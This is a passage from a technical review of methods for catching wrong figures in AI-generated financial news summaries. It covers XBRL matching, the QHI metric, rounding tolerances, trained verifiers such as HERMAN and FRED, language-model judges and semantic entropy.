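Matching works better when the source already labels its figures. American companies tag the figures in their filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, its period and its unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check models' answers to questions about filings. A language model proposes which facts and formula the answer needs, and the program looks up the tagged values and does the calculation itself.

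Across six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it also did not accept many correct ones. On one set of 403 questions answered by GPT-5.5, it accepted 282 correct answers, rejected 28 correct ones and left 80 undecided. In one case it checked a correct 2025 figure against the 2026 accounts. News articles have no such tags, so a program has to infer the labels from the prose, the task at which CQE was weakest.

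### Correct figures that the source doesn't state

The opposite failure is a false alarm on a derived figure, such as the food company's "operating profit of about £213m".

Counts from Cao and colleagues suggest that a simple matcher would flag about 24 of every 100 figures in Claude 2.1's summaries, but only two or three of those would be errors. It would also miss one or two figures that appear in the source but are used for the wrong thing. About nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, so an editor would soon stop reading them.

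The obvious remedy, letting the program do arithmetic, creates accidental matches. Eleven figures make 55 pairs. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair (in either order) gives 275 results, and a wrong figure may well be close to one of them. If a summary gave the food company's full-year revenue as £5.1bn, the program could match it by adding £2.6bn and £2.5bn, the first-half revenues from two different years. With a 5% tolerance, "revenue rose 12%" would pass because the 4% growth rate and the 8.2% margin add up to 12.2%.

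A safer approach is to allow only calculations that make financial sense. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that does this with 47 formula templates when checking answers to financial questions. The system identifies the formula a claim implies, finds the inputs in the document's tables and recalculates the result. Its F1 score on calculated figures was 90.2 out of 100. The program must still choose the right inputs, and a template for adding two half-years would need to check that they belong to the same year.

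Another response is to treat any figure missing from the source as suspect. The study often cited for this is *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2023). Three annotators checked names and quantities in 50 summaries that BART, an older summarisation model, had produced from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They could infer only 29% of the items that were missing from the article and classed the other 71% as hallucinations.

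The 29% is based on a small number of cases. The annotators examined 290 items, half of which had no exact match in the article. The percentages imply that 86 of those 145 were variations of something in the article, such as a date in another format. The other 59 were absent, though the annotators could infer 17 of them. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. Exact matching is also a weak test, since only 42 of the 145 unmatched items were hallucinations.

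The result may not carry over to figures, because Akani and colleagues counted quantities together with people, places and organisations and gave no separate result for them. Unlike a missing name, a missing figure can sometimes be calculated from others in the source, as a growth rate can from two revenues. Most of the figures that Cao and colleagues found in Claude 2.0's summaries but not in the source were of this kind. The share that a reader can infer seems to depend heavily on the model and the type of text, so a checker for financial news shouldn't be built on the assumption that most figures missing from the source are wrong.

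The annotators also judged that 10% of the items that did appear in the article were used incorrectly, so a match is only moderate evidence that a summary is right.

### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues turn matching into a score, the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI). It accepts a figure if any of four tests finds a match: the same value in standard form, a value within 5%, a value calculated from others, or the same date after conversion (such as "last Tuesday" to a calendar date). The program records the noun phrase attached to each figure, but uses it only to choose between several matching numbers. "The job cuts will cost £45m" would therefore match even if the source's only £45m referred to something else.

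The index compares the source with two summaries, the one under test and a human-written reference. Let S, R and G be the number of figures in the source, the reference and the generated summary. SR, SG and RG are the numbers that two of them share, and SRG is the number common to all three. The index has five factors:

| Factor | Formula |
|---|---|
| Extractiveness (EF) | 3 × SRG ÷ (S + R + G) |
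| Positive hallucination (PH) | 2 × RG ÷ (R + G) |
| Over-focus (OF) | 2 × SG ÷ (S + G) |
| Negative hallucination (NH) | (G − RG − SG + SRG) ÷ G |
| Lost focus (LF) | (R − SR + SRG) ÷ (R + G) |

The first two count in the summary's favour and the other three against it. Writing exp(x) for e raised to the power x, the score is:

QHI = [exp(EF) + exp(PH)] ÷ [exp(EF) + exp(PH) + exp(OF) + exp(NH) + exp(LF)]

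A higher score is meant to indicate fewer hallucinations. Katwe and colleagues combine the QHI with similar indexes for names and for relations (who did what to whom) by taking the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

### What the study found

One of the study's two parts covers 800 articles, including 200 "financial" news stories selected from CNN and the Daily Mail, which average 11.4 figures each. The summaries were the output of two models, the first three sentences of each article, the reference summary, and a copy of the reference with deliberate errors such as swapped numbers. A valid index should rank the corrupted copy last, but the paper doesn't report whether the QHI did.

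The paper reports that 39.2% of the errors in the financial summaries involved quantities, compared with 17.5% to 19.8% in the news, medical and legal ones. This fits the idea that figures are a particular problem in financial news, but the paper does not explain how it counted the errors and gives no QHI scores for the financial articles.

The other part compares the index with existing human ratings of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems for 100 general news articles. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

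| Comparison with human ratings | QHI alone | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking 16 systems by overall quality | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Ranking 16 systems by factual consistency | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Ranking individual summaries by factual consistency | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The composite's 0.66 was the study's best result, but it measures agreement with an average that includes fluency and relevance. On factual consistency, the QHI was almost unrelated to human judgment. Even its 0.39 could easily be due to chance, since Katwe and colleagues note that another method's correlation of 0.41 was not statistically significant with 16 systems. For individual summaries, ROUGE-L, which only measures shared word sequences, scored 0.14.

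These ratings are a poor test of an index for figures. Most of the summaries (82%) had the top mark for consistency, and a rater could have marked the others down for an error that didn't involve a figure, such as a wrong name. One table describes the comparison as using "quantity-specific human judgments", but according to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers collected no new human data, and the existing ratings have no category for numbers. The QHI may judge figures better than these results suggest, but the study doesn't show that it does.

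### Why a perfect summary scores about 0.50

The formula has problems. It gives a score of about 0.50 (5.44 ÷ 10.80) when the source, the reference and the summary contain exactly the same figures, because extractiveness, positive hallucination and over-focus are all 1, negative hallucination is 0 and lost focus is 0.5. It gives about 0.30 (2 ÷ 6.72) when the summary invents every figure and the reference takes all of its figures from the source, because negative hallucination is then 1 and the other factors are 0.

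The range is narrow for two reasons. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential adds between 1 and 2.72 to the sum. Two of the formulas also don't match their descriptions. Over-focus is supposed to count source figures that the reference left out, but the formula counts every figure that the summary shares with the source. Lost focus is supposed to count omissions, but it is 0.5 for a summary that omits nothing.

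Under the published formula, the QHI can't rise above about 0.51, whatever the texts contain, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the figures are wrong. One of the paper's examples has a QHI of 0.95, so the software may use a different formula.

The order of the scores is a bigger problem than their range. Suppose the reference summary of the food company's results is "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn", and four models each write a line with two figures. The source has seven figures, not counting references to time.

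| Generated summary | Wrong figures | QHI |
|---|---|---|
| "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn." | None | 0.51 |
| "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £3.6bn." | One | 0.41 |
| "It will cut 1,200 jobs and save £45m a year." | None | 0.36 |
| "Half-year revenue rose 20% to £3.6bn." | Both | 0.30 |

The third line is correct but scores lower than the second, which overstates revenue by £1bn. It loses points because it includes different facts from the reference summary. Publishers also have no reference summary for breaking news. Without one, a summary that copies the source's figures exactly scores 0.30, the same as a summary that invents them all.

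The composite score is even less sensitive to invented figures. It is about 0.53 when the three texts have identical content, and replacing every figure with an invented one lowers it only to 0.42. For checking news, a list of unmatched figures would be more useful than either score, because an editor could look each one up.

### How much difference to allow

The 5% tolerance would let the food company's revenue from last year pass for this year's, and it is also too loose for margins and interest rates. A program using it would accept an operating margin of 8.4% when the source gives 8.2%, or an interest rate of 4.40% when the source gives 4.25%, a difference of 15 basis points. If a central bank raises its rate from 5.25% to 5.50%, a summary can report the old rate as the new one and still pass.

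Company reporting has a better principle, which is to allow for rounding. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* treats a reported 12 as anything from 11.5 to 12.5, and accepts a total if some set of unrounded values could have produced the published ones. XBRL International, which maintains the tagging format, finalised the specification in February 2023, after an earlier version that ignored rounding had caused false warnings. Hall and colleagues similarly allow half a unit in the last digit that a filing reports, such as £0.5m for a figure given to the nearest million.

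Both rules need changing before they suit summaries. If a filing gives revenue of £2,604m, the VeriFin rule would reject "£2.6bn", which is ordinary rounding. The XBRL rule uses overlapping ranges, so it would accept "£2.58bn" when the source gives only £2.6bn, although the source doesn't support the extra digit. A summary may be less precise than its source but not more, so the summary's last digit should set the tolerance.

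The table lists rules proposed on this basis. They come from reasoning, not a published standard, and nobody seems to have tested them on financial news.

| Type of figure | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money and counts | The source's figure must round to the summary's | £2,604m can become £2.6bn |
| Margins and growth rates | The same, with percentages and percentage points kept apart | 8.2% can become 8%, but not 8.4% |
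| Interest rates, share prices and earnings per share | Exact | 4.25% can't become 4.3% |
| Dates and periods | Exact after calendar conversion, though a broader period is allowed | "7 April" can become "April" |
| Converted currencies | Accept only if the source gives the converted amount or an exchange rate | £45m can't become dollars without one |
| Derived figures | Recalculate from the source, then apply the rounding rule | Operating profit can be "about £213m" or "about £210m" |
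| "More than", "nearly" | Check the limit that the words imply | "More than 1,000 jobs" fits 1,200 |

Checking only for correct rounding can be too loose, because it would accept £3bn for £2.6bn. It helps to also require the rounded figure to be within 5% of the source figure. Rules for approximate wording need care too, because words such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of the false alarms in FinGround.

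Small errors are hard to catch even with a more elaborate system. Guo and colleagues report that FinGround caught 90.2% of hallucinated claims overall, but only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the correct figure.

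## What do checkers trained on faulty summaries add?

Simple matching misses errors where the summary takes a figure that the source gives for something else, and rules that tie each figure to its subject are hard to write. Some researchers therefore train a model, called a *verifier*, to check whether the source supports the summary or a particular figure in it. Training one takes thousands of faulty summaries with the errors marked. Few people have collected these by hand, so researchers usually make them by adding errors to good summaries. HERMAN, the 2020 checker, applied this idea to figures.

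### How HERMAN works

Zhao and colleagues built and used the checker in five steps:

1. **Find the figures.** A tagging program marks every quantity in an XSum article and its reference summary, and records its type.
2. **Make a faulty copy.** The figures in the summary give way to randomly chosen figures of the same type from the article, a date for a date or a sum of money for a sum of money. If the article has no replacement to offer, the program discards the pair.
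3. **Label both versions.** The original summary and its figures get the label "verified", and the copy and its swapped figures get "unverified".
4. **Train the verifier.** A small neural network reads the first 400 tokens of the article and one of the summaries, and learns to predict the label of each figure and of the whole summary. The figure labels carry about two-thirds of the weight in training.
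5. **Re-rank.** A summarisation model writes several candidate summaries of a new article. HERMAN scores each one, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the final summary.

For our food company, "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn" might become "Half-year revenue rose 8.5% to £45m". Both new figures come from the source, so HERMAN is trained on errors that attach a real figure to the wrong thing.

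On new examples made in the same way, HERMAN's F1 score was about 77 out of 100 for supported figures and 73 for swapped ones. It judged whole summaries correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores are respectable for a small network, but they depend on the labels being right.

### Labels that reward the wrong habit

HERMAN's training data labels every reference summary "verified", even though most XSum summaries with figures contain at least one that doesn't appear in the same form in the article. The "unverified" examples are made by swapping in figures that always come from the article. So a figure that appears in the article is more likely to be labelled "unverified" than "verified".

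On the XSum counts given earlier, at most about 29% of the "verified" summaries share a figure with the article, while all the "unverified" ones do. By a rough calculation, a program that reverses matching, flagging figures that are in the article and passing those that aren't, would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 80% for HERMAN. The 85% assumes one figure per summary and test pairs that resemble the whole dataset, so it could be some way off. But a checker could clearly do well on this test without learning to tell whether an article supports a figure.

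HERMAN doesn't seem to have learned the reverse rule outright. For a BBC story about savings rates, it ranked a summary with the article's figure of "more than 1,000" rate cuts in the past year above one with "more than 1,500", a figure not in the article.

The swaps also never produce a figure that is missing from the article, so they don't turn £45m into £450m, or pounds into dollars, unless the article contains the wrong version too. In training, figures missing from the article occur only in reference summaries, where they count as verified. The "$5m (£3.2m)" fine in the RBS summary would have looked much like them.

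### What re-ranking achieved

Zhao and colleagues re-ranked the output of three summarisation models and scored it with ROUGE. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the version of ROUGE that counts single words shared with the reference summary. The last column shows the change in the number of summaries with at least one figure.

| Summarisation model | Original choice | HERMAN's choice | Shortest candidate | Summaries with a figure, after HERMAN |
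|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.57 | 44.79 | 45.40 | +3% |
| BERTSum | 38.86 | 39.06 | 38.71 | +17% |
| TConvS2S | 31.80 | 31.85 | 30.99 | +26% |

The gains in ROUGE are tiny, and for BART, picking the shortest candidate would have worked better. ROUGE is a poor test of figures anyway, because it measures word overlap. The incorrect "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £3.6bn" shares five of its six words with the correct line. When an XSum reference contains a figure that the article lacks, a summary that invents the same figure gets a higher score.

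Zhao and colleagues take the last column as a good sign, since HERMAN encourages summaries to include quantities. The result could also be a side effect of training, because the training set appears to have contained no summaries without figures, so HERMAN had no examples showing that leaving a figure out is safe. More figures also mean more chances for error, and the study did not count how many of the added figures were right.

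Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one figure. All three agreed on the more faithful summary in 19 pairs, choosing HERMAN's in 12 and the original in 7. The other 18 pairs split evenly. If re-ranking made no difference, a result at least as good as 12 to 7 would still occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Some of HERMAN's 12 wins weren't correct summaries either. One said car insurance premiums were rising "by 9.5%", when a tax was rising *to* 9.5%. The alternative said 9%, and the volunteers preferred the number that was in the article. One of the losses is harder to excuse. The original summary correctly said a girl was three, as stated in the article's first sentence, but HERMAN promoted a candidate that said she was six.

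In 21 trials, at least two of the three volunteers thought both summaries equally unfaithful. For example, an article reported that shares in the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair had fallen "more than 5%". The original summary put the fall at 6% and the one HERMAN selected put it at 7%. Re-ranking can't help when every candidate is wrong, as will often happen if the model is likely to include a figure that the source never gives. A publisher could reject any summary that scores below a set minimum, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

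### Do made-up errors prepare a checker for real ones?

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, criticised the family of methods that includes HERMAN, partly because those methods assume that reference summaries are factual. They trained checkers on summaries with swapped names and numbers, negated sentences and similar errors, then tested them on errors that summarisation models had made. They averaged the accuracy on sound and faulty summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

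The checkers scored over 90% on new artificial errors. They scored 72% to 77% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and only 51% to 54% on real XSum summaries. The likely reason is that 60% of the errors BART made on XSum added material that wasn't in the article, and a checker trained on swaps doesn't learn to detect such additions. The test covered errors of every kind and did not include HERMAN, but there is little reason to expect HERMAN to avoid this problem.

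Real examples worked much better. Trained on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words, Goyal and Durrett's best checker reached 79% on XSum. But the best checker trained this way scored only 56% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so a publisher would probably need marked examples from its own summariser and its own kind of story.

A trained checker may not beat simple word matching. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, tested one trained on XSum summaries with artificially replaced words. On CNN and Daily Mail sentences chosen because they were likely to contain errors, its best F1 score was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that looked for the summary's words in the article scored 0.39. On ordinary summaries, where only 0.4% of words were hallucinated, the checker scored 0.17 and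 the word-matching program 0.19. The checker was tested on a different kind of summary from the one it was trained on, which makes this an unfair test but is fairly typical of practice.

The more recent evidence is mixed. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that success on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to naturally occurring ones. Outside finance, however, the *HalluPeer* (2026) checker, trained only on synthetic errors in reviews of scientific papers, found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews. It also raised a false alarm 22.1% of the time. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the 20 correct warnings came with about 250 false ones.

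### FRED: finding and correcting errors in financial answers

FRED, from the company Pegasi AI, brings the method to finance and uses a wider range of errors. It adapts *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), which trained a model on general text to mark errors and suggest corrections. Tan and colleagues started with correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, two collections of questions about financial reports. They had language models insert errors of six types:

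- **Numerical:** a wrong amount, percentage or ratio.
- **Temporal:** a wrong date or period.
- **Entity:** a wrong company, place or product.
- **Relation:** a wrong link or direction, such as "decreased" for "increased".
- **Contradictory:** a whole sentence that conflicts with the source.
- **Unverifiable:** a whole sentence that the source can't confirm.

Each error carries tags that record its type and, for the first four types, the original wording. In one example, a language model changes the due date of some bonds from September 2018 to August 2008 and adds a sentence claiming that the proceeds paid for "confidential environmental initiatives". A program then removes the tags to produce the faulty text. The model being trained receives this text and the source, and must reproduce the tags and the corrections. Because language models write the errors, a wrong figure needn't come from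 elsewhere in the source, as it does in HERMAN's swaps.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned four small models (Phi-4, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B) on up to 36,000 examples and compared them with OpenAI's o3, which was given only instructions and one worked example. In the table, precision is the share of a model's flags that were right, and recall is the share of errors that it found. The last row gives the range of scores from three language models that rated how well the source supported the corrected text. The uncorrected text scored 40 to 44.

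| | o3 | Phi-4, fine-tuned | Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors: precision | 37.2 | 94.2 | 46.6 |
| Numerical errors: recall | 87.1 | 79.0 | 56.7 |
| Numerical errors: F1 | 52.2 | 86.0 | 51.1 |
| Temporal errors: F1 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 66.2 |
| Any error: F1 | 90.3 | 97.5 | 88.3 |
| Support after editing | 90–95 | 85–91 | 69–78 |

Phi-4's lead on numerical errors comes entirely from precision. o3 found more numerical errors, but nearly two-thirds of its "numerical" flags were wrong. Some of those flags may have marked real errors with the wrong label. o3 found only 19% of the errors that Tan and colleagues call contradictory, although it flagged 94.5% of the faulty passages as faulty. It may well have labeled contradictory sentences "numerical" when the contradiction was about a number. Phi-4 learned the study's labels through fine-tuning, whereas o3 had to infer them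 from the prompt. An editor who wants to know whether a figure is wrong would care more about o3's higher recall than about the label.

o3 was also the better editor according to two of the three judges, and Phi-4 was ahead by only 0.4 points with the third. So the small model is better at marking errors in the required format, but probably not at putting them right. There is some doubt about what it was up against, too, because the paper describes o3 as "also known as GPT-4-o", which is a different model.

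The study includes no news summaries, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that all their test errors were synthetic. The same procedure produced the training and test errors, so the fine-tuned models could learn patterns specific to that procedure. Goyal and Durrett's checkers show how far a score like 97.5 can fall on real text.

Even if the score held up, most warnings in a newsroom could be false. About two-thirds of FRED's training passages contained an error. If the test passages had the same mix, Phi-4 wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the error-free ones. Suppose that 2% of a publisher's summaries have a wrong figure, or 20 in every 1,000. The checker would catch about 19 and raise 34 false alarms, so nearly two in three warnings would be wrong. That might still be worth an editor's time, since it means checking 53 summaries instead of 1,000.

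### Asking whether the figure follows from the source

Other verifiers judge *entailment*, whether one text follows from another, instead of marking or correcting errors. The model receives a source and a claim, such as "Half-year revenue rose 4%", and answers yes or no. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to do this for numerical claims from company documents.

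Examples with the answer "no" keep the claim unchanged and alter the document. One method changes the relevant value, another moves it to a different year or company, and a third removes all the evidence for the claim. The third method gives the verifier examples of invented figures, because the claim's figure no longer appears anywhere in the document. Examples with the answer "yes" reword the claim or shorten the document.

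Training raised the verifier's F1 score from 67 to 86 on the study's own test, close to GPT-4o's 90. On two outside collections of financial claims, FinDVer and Fin-Fact, it scored 71 and 61. The scores count supported claims as the positive class, so they can be turned into error rates:

| Test | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own data | 88% | 15% |
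| FinDVer | 93% | 42% |
| Fin-Fact | 88% | 53% |

The verifier still catches most bad claims on unfamiliar data, but it also rejects about half of the good ones. That would be too many false alarms for a newsroom, where nearly all the figures are right.

Sharma and colleagues also retrained the verifier without each type of example in turn. Leaving out the altered values lowered the F1 score by only 0.15 points, while leaving out the reworded claims lowered it by almost 20 points. The other faulty examples may have compensated for the missing altered values, and the study reports no separate score for detecting such errors. Still, training on many ways of stating a correct figure seems at least as important for a verifier as training on wrong figures. HERMAN was trained on one correct version of each summary, with no rewordings.

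FinGround, the system with formula templates, has the best results on errors that models really made. Guo and colleagues trained its 8-billion-parameter verifier on 3,200 examples labelled by GPT-4o, only 300 of which contained deliberately inserted errors. They tested it on 1,200 answers that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had written about company filings. The verifier scored 91.4 overall and did worst on plain numerical claims, at 88.1, compared with 92.3 for dates and periods and 95.6 for facts about people and companies. Three finance experts independently labelled the claims in 200 of the answers, and the verifier scored 90.8 against their labels. It scored about 88 on answers by Llama and Claude models, which it had not seen in training.

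Vectara's general-purpose detector scored 76.3 on the same answers, and 81.7 after some adjustment for finance. Guo and colleagues found that general entailment models fail on ratios and margins even with the right passage in front of them, because checking these figures requires reasoning. This is why FinGround uses formulas to check derived figures. In a four-week trial, analysts still reported 27 errors that the system had missed, 56% of which involved calculated figures. The true number was probably higher, since analysts could only report errors they noticed.

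FinGround also rewrites the claims it rejects. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the source, but 4.1% had a new error. One answer gave the rise in an operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. The system changed this to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. The new figure is much closer, but the mistake is harder to spot, so a publisher may be better off having the checker flag figures and an editor correct them.

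Some of the newest work relies less on training. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking AI agents that do financial tasks, uses a language model to pick out the figures and their context, then applies fixed rules. These rules discard any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence, and they treat a figure from the wrong period as an error even if the calculation is correct. Of the 190 agent errors the study counted, 76% involved a value that was missing from the cited source or inconsistent with it. Rules can catch many of these errors without training on faulty text.

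None of these verifiers has a published score for wrong figures in summaries of financial news. The material for such a test partly exists, because the artificial passages that Pawar and colleagues used include news articles, and numerical errors are a separate category. The models made the errors in the summaries themselves, so these errors are a better test than swapped figures.

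## Can a language model spot a wrong figure, or reveal one by its own uncertainty?

A publisher without the labelled examples needed to train a verifier can ask a general language model to check each claim in the summary against the article. Researchers call such a model a *judge*. Another approach, which doesn't use the article, is to look for signs that the model writing the summary was unsure, such as an amount that changes when it writes the summary again. The evidence for judges is much better. They are often good at noticing a changed number, though many also flag correct text. On summaries of financial texts, the uncertainty methods have mostly done no better than guessing.

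### How many wrong numbers judges catch

The most useful results on numerical errors come from *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), which used questions about company filings. The paper had a language model write faulty answers of nine types, then tested whether a judge detected the faults. The judge missed 6.8% of 400 numerical errors, 11.1% of errors in dates and periods, 17.6% of wrong names, and 38.2% of cases of faulty reasoning. The paper's counts imply that the judge wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound answers.

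Numerical errors may have been easy to catch because most were small edits that changed only a number in the answer. Chen and colleagues found that, for several types of error, the judge was more likely to miss the error when the answer's wording differed more from that of the correct answer. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a similar pattern for steps in mathematical reasoning, where OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93.1% of single-number swaps but 81.1% of moderate rewrites. A news summary rewords most of the article, so a judge may well miss more than 6.8% of the wrong figures in it.

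A revised prompt cut missed numerical errors to 1.1%, but according to the paper, the revised judge also received the correct answer. A newsroom checking a new summary would not have that answer.

Models can do far worse when the prompt doesn't ask for a careful check. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Telling the models to verify the content raised their detection rate for all errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. The same instruction would probably help with news summaries, though they are much shorter than manuscripts.

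### Why the judge needs the article

Some judges receive only the text they are meant to check, without its source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same claims with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims caught and the share of sound claims passed, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Having the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

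Without the source, a model can judge a figure only by whether it is plausible. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong figures into analyses of company filings and asked five models to flag anything suspicious. (Bhushan Pawar is not the Urja Pawar who led the BNY study.) The models caught 51% to 87% of the wrong figures. They did better on percentages (71% to 98%) than on dollar amounts (49% to 86%), probably because a margin that is ten points too high looks odd, while a large company's costs could plausibly fall within a wide range. For example, one altered figure put Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2bn instead of $63.1bn, and both are believable.

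GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% to 50.9% after other models had worked the figures into a polished report. Part of that fall may have occurred because some wrong figures no longer appeared in the report, so GPT-4o couldn't flag them. In another of the study's experiments, only 61% of the wrong figures survived to the final report when nobody checked them. The detection rates also don't measure false alarms, so a model that flagged every number would have scored 100%.

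Giving a judge more material can make it worse. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct human-written summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. This is probably because two good summaries can contain different facts, and the judge treats the difference as an error. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut unfounded complaints by only about 14%.

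### Judges disagree about what to flag

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 808 Korean conversations about finance, half of which contained an inserted error. The judges received the source documents for each answer. The last column below is calculated from the study's accuracy and recall figures.

| Judge | Errors caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
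| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% |

Llama 3.1 8B caught the most errors because it flagged nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best judge overall, but if these rates held for the 1,000 summaries in the FRED example, it would catch about 17 of the 20 faulty ones and still leave an editor with 109 false alarms to check.

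These rates cover errors of every kind. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models missed fewer number errors but were only slightly better at detecting misunderstood financial terms. Cho and colleagues also report that in tests of a working financial chatbot, experts found 224 hallucinations, including 22 number errors and 73 invented details. A judge's overall score therefore depends mostly on how well it detects errors other than wrong numbers.

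False alarms were even more common in *FinVerBench*, which tests whether models can tell if a company's financial statements are consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. The prompt listed accounting relationships to check, which may have led models to report errors where information was only missing. The best-calibrated model flagged none of the 43 clean statements and caught every error when the figures were unrounded. With realistic rounding, it caught 79% of the errors. News stories round their figures heavily, so errors will also be harder to catch for a judge that checks derived figures.

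Whether a model flags too much or too little seems to depend on the model. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some models consistently marked too many errors in summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews, while others marked too few. A publisher would need to measure the rates of false alarms and missed errors on its own summaries, and do so again whenever it changed the model.

The more sentences a summary has, the more likely a model is to disagree with a person about at least one of them. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 summary sentences as faithful, unfaithful or unclear. Qwen3-32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 28.6%. At a rate of 10%, the model and the person would disagree on at least one sentence in 41% of five-sentence summaries, if the disagreements were independent.

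### Summaries with no clear verdict

Some of these disagreements have no right answer. For example, one news item reads, "The company will cut 1,200 jobs and expects yearly savings of £45m." The summary reads, "Cutting 1,200 jobs will save the food company £45m a year." Both figures are in the source. Most readers would assume that the savings come from the job cuts, but a strict reader could object that the item doesn't quite say so. A judge could reasonably pass or reject the summary line.

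For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had linguists check 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and the linguists found 131 (17%) ambiguous. Language-model judges agreed better with human labels once the researchers removed these sentences, so some of their apparent failures come from forcing a yes-or-no answer.

*FaithBench* labels unclear cases "questionable". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that its judge, FaithJudge, flagged 38 of 67 questionable summaries and passed 29, which is close to an even split. On clear cases from the same deliberately difficult collection, the best judge without examples had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. FaithJudge reached 84.0%, but its prompt included nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. Supplying such marked summaries is practical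 for a leaderboard that reuses its articles, but not for breaking news.

Another way to find more errors is to have judges debate. Koupaee and colleagues assigned two copies of Llama 3 to argue that a summary was faithful and two to argue that it wasn't, then let them respond to one another for up to three rounds. Debate increased balanced accuracy from 56–68% for a single judge to 67–75%, but it also produced more false alarms. The arguments may be more useful than the verdicts, because they helped another model identify ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 71%. A publisher could send those sentences to an editor instead of accepting a doubtful yes or no.

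### Semantic entropy

Methods based on uncertainty start from the idea that a model is more likely to vary a claim when it is guessing. *Semantic entropy* measures this variation. A program asks the model for several summaries of the same article, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of summaries in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of the food company's results. Six put the yearly savings at £45m and four put them at £450m, and they agree on everything else. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If all ten had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

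Now suppose all ten summaries make the same tenfold error and give £450m. They form one group, so the semantic entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0, which indicates no uncertainty despite the error.

The score in the first case also doesn't show which amount is correct. It would still be 0.67 if six summaries had the wrong figure and four had the right one. An editor can conclude from a high score only that something in the summary needs checking.

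Models risk repeating the same error. A model that misreads a label in an article once may well do so every time, and Li and Liu's fine-tuned models repeated invented amounts even across unrelated texts.

### The BNY test on financial summaries

Pawar and colleagues at BNY tested 13 uncertainty methods on seven benchmarks with four models. The benchmarks included questions about general knowledge, finance and law, as well as handwritten cheques. The most relevant benchmark used synthetic financial texts of about 500 words, 171 of which had usable labels.

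The texts contained traps meant to cause ten types of error in the summaries: wrong numbers, confused dates, swapped names, lost negations, invented causes, unsupported inferences, invented details, merged claims, dropped qualifiers and over-broad claims. Some texts had no traps. Texts designed to cause numerical errors had at least eight figures, including close pairs such as $14.2bn and $14.8bn.

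For each text, the program collected ten summaries from a model and calculated the model's uncertainty. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all ten summaries fell into one group, so standard semantic entropy was zero. This happened in 39% of hallucinated cases on a benchmark of ambiguous general questions.

The table shows how well three methods separated hallucinated from sound cases. Each method's score is the chance that it assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen hallucinated case than to a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The "graded similarity" method (Von Neumann entropy) uses the degree of similarity between every pair of summaries instead of groups. TopK uses token probabilities, explained below.

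| Model that wrote the summaries | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK |
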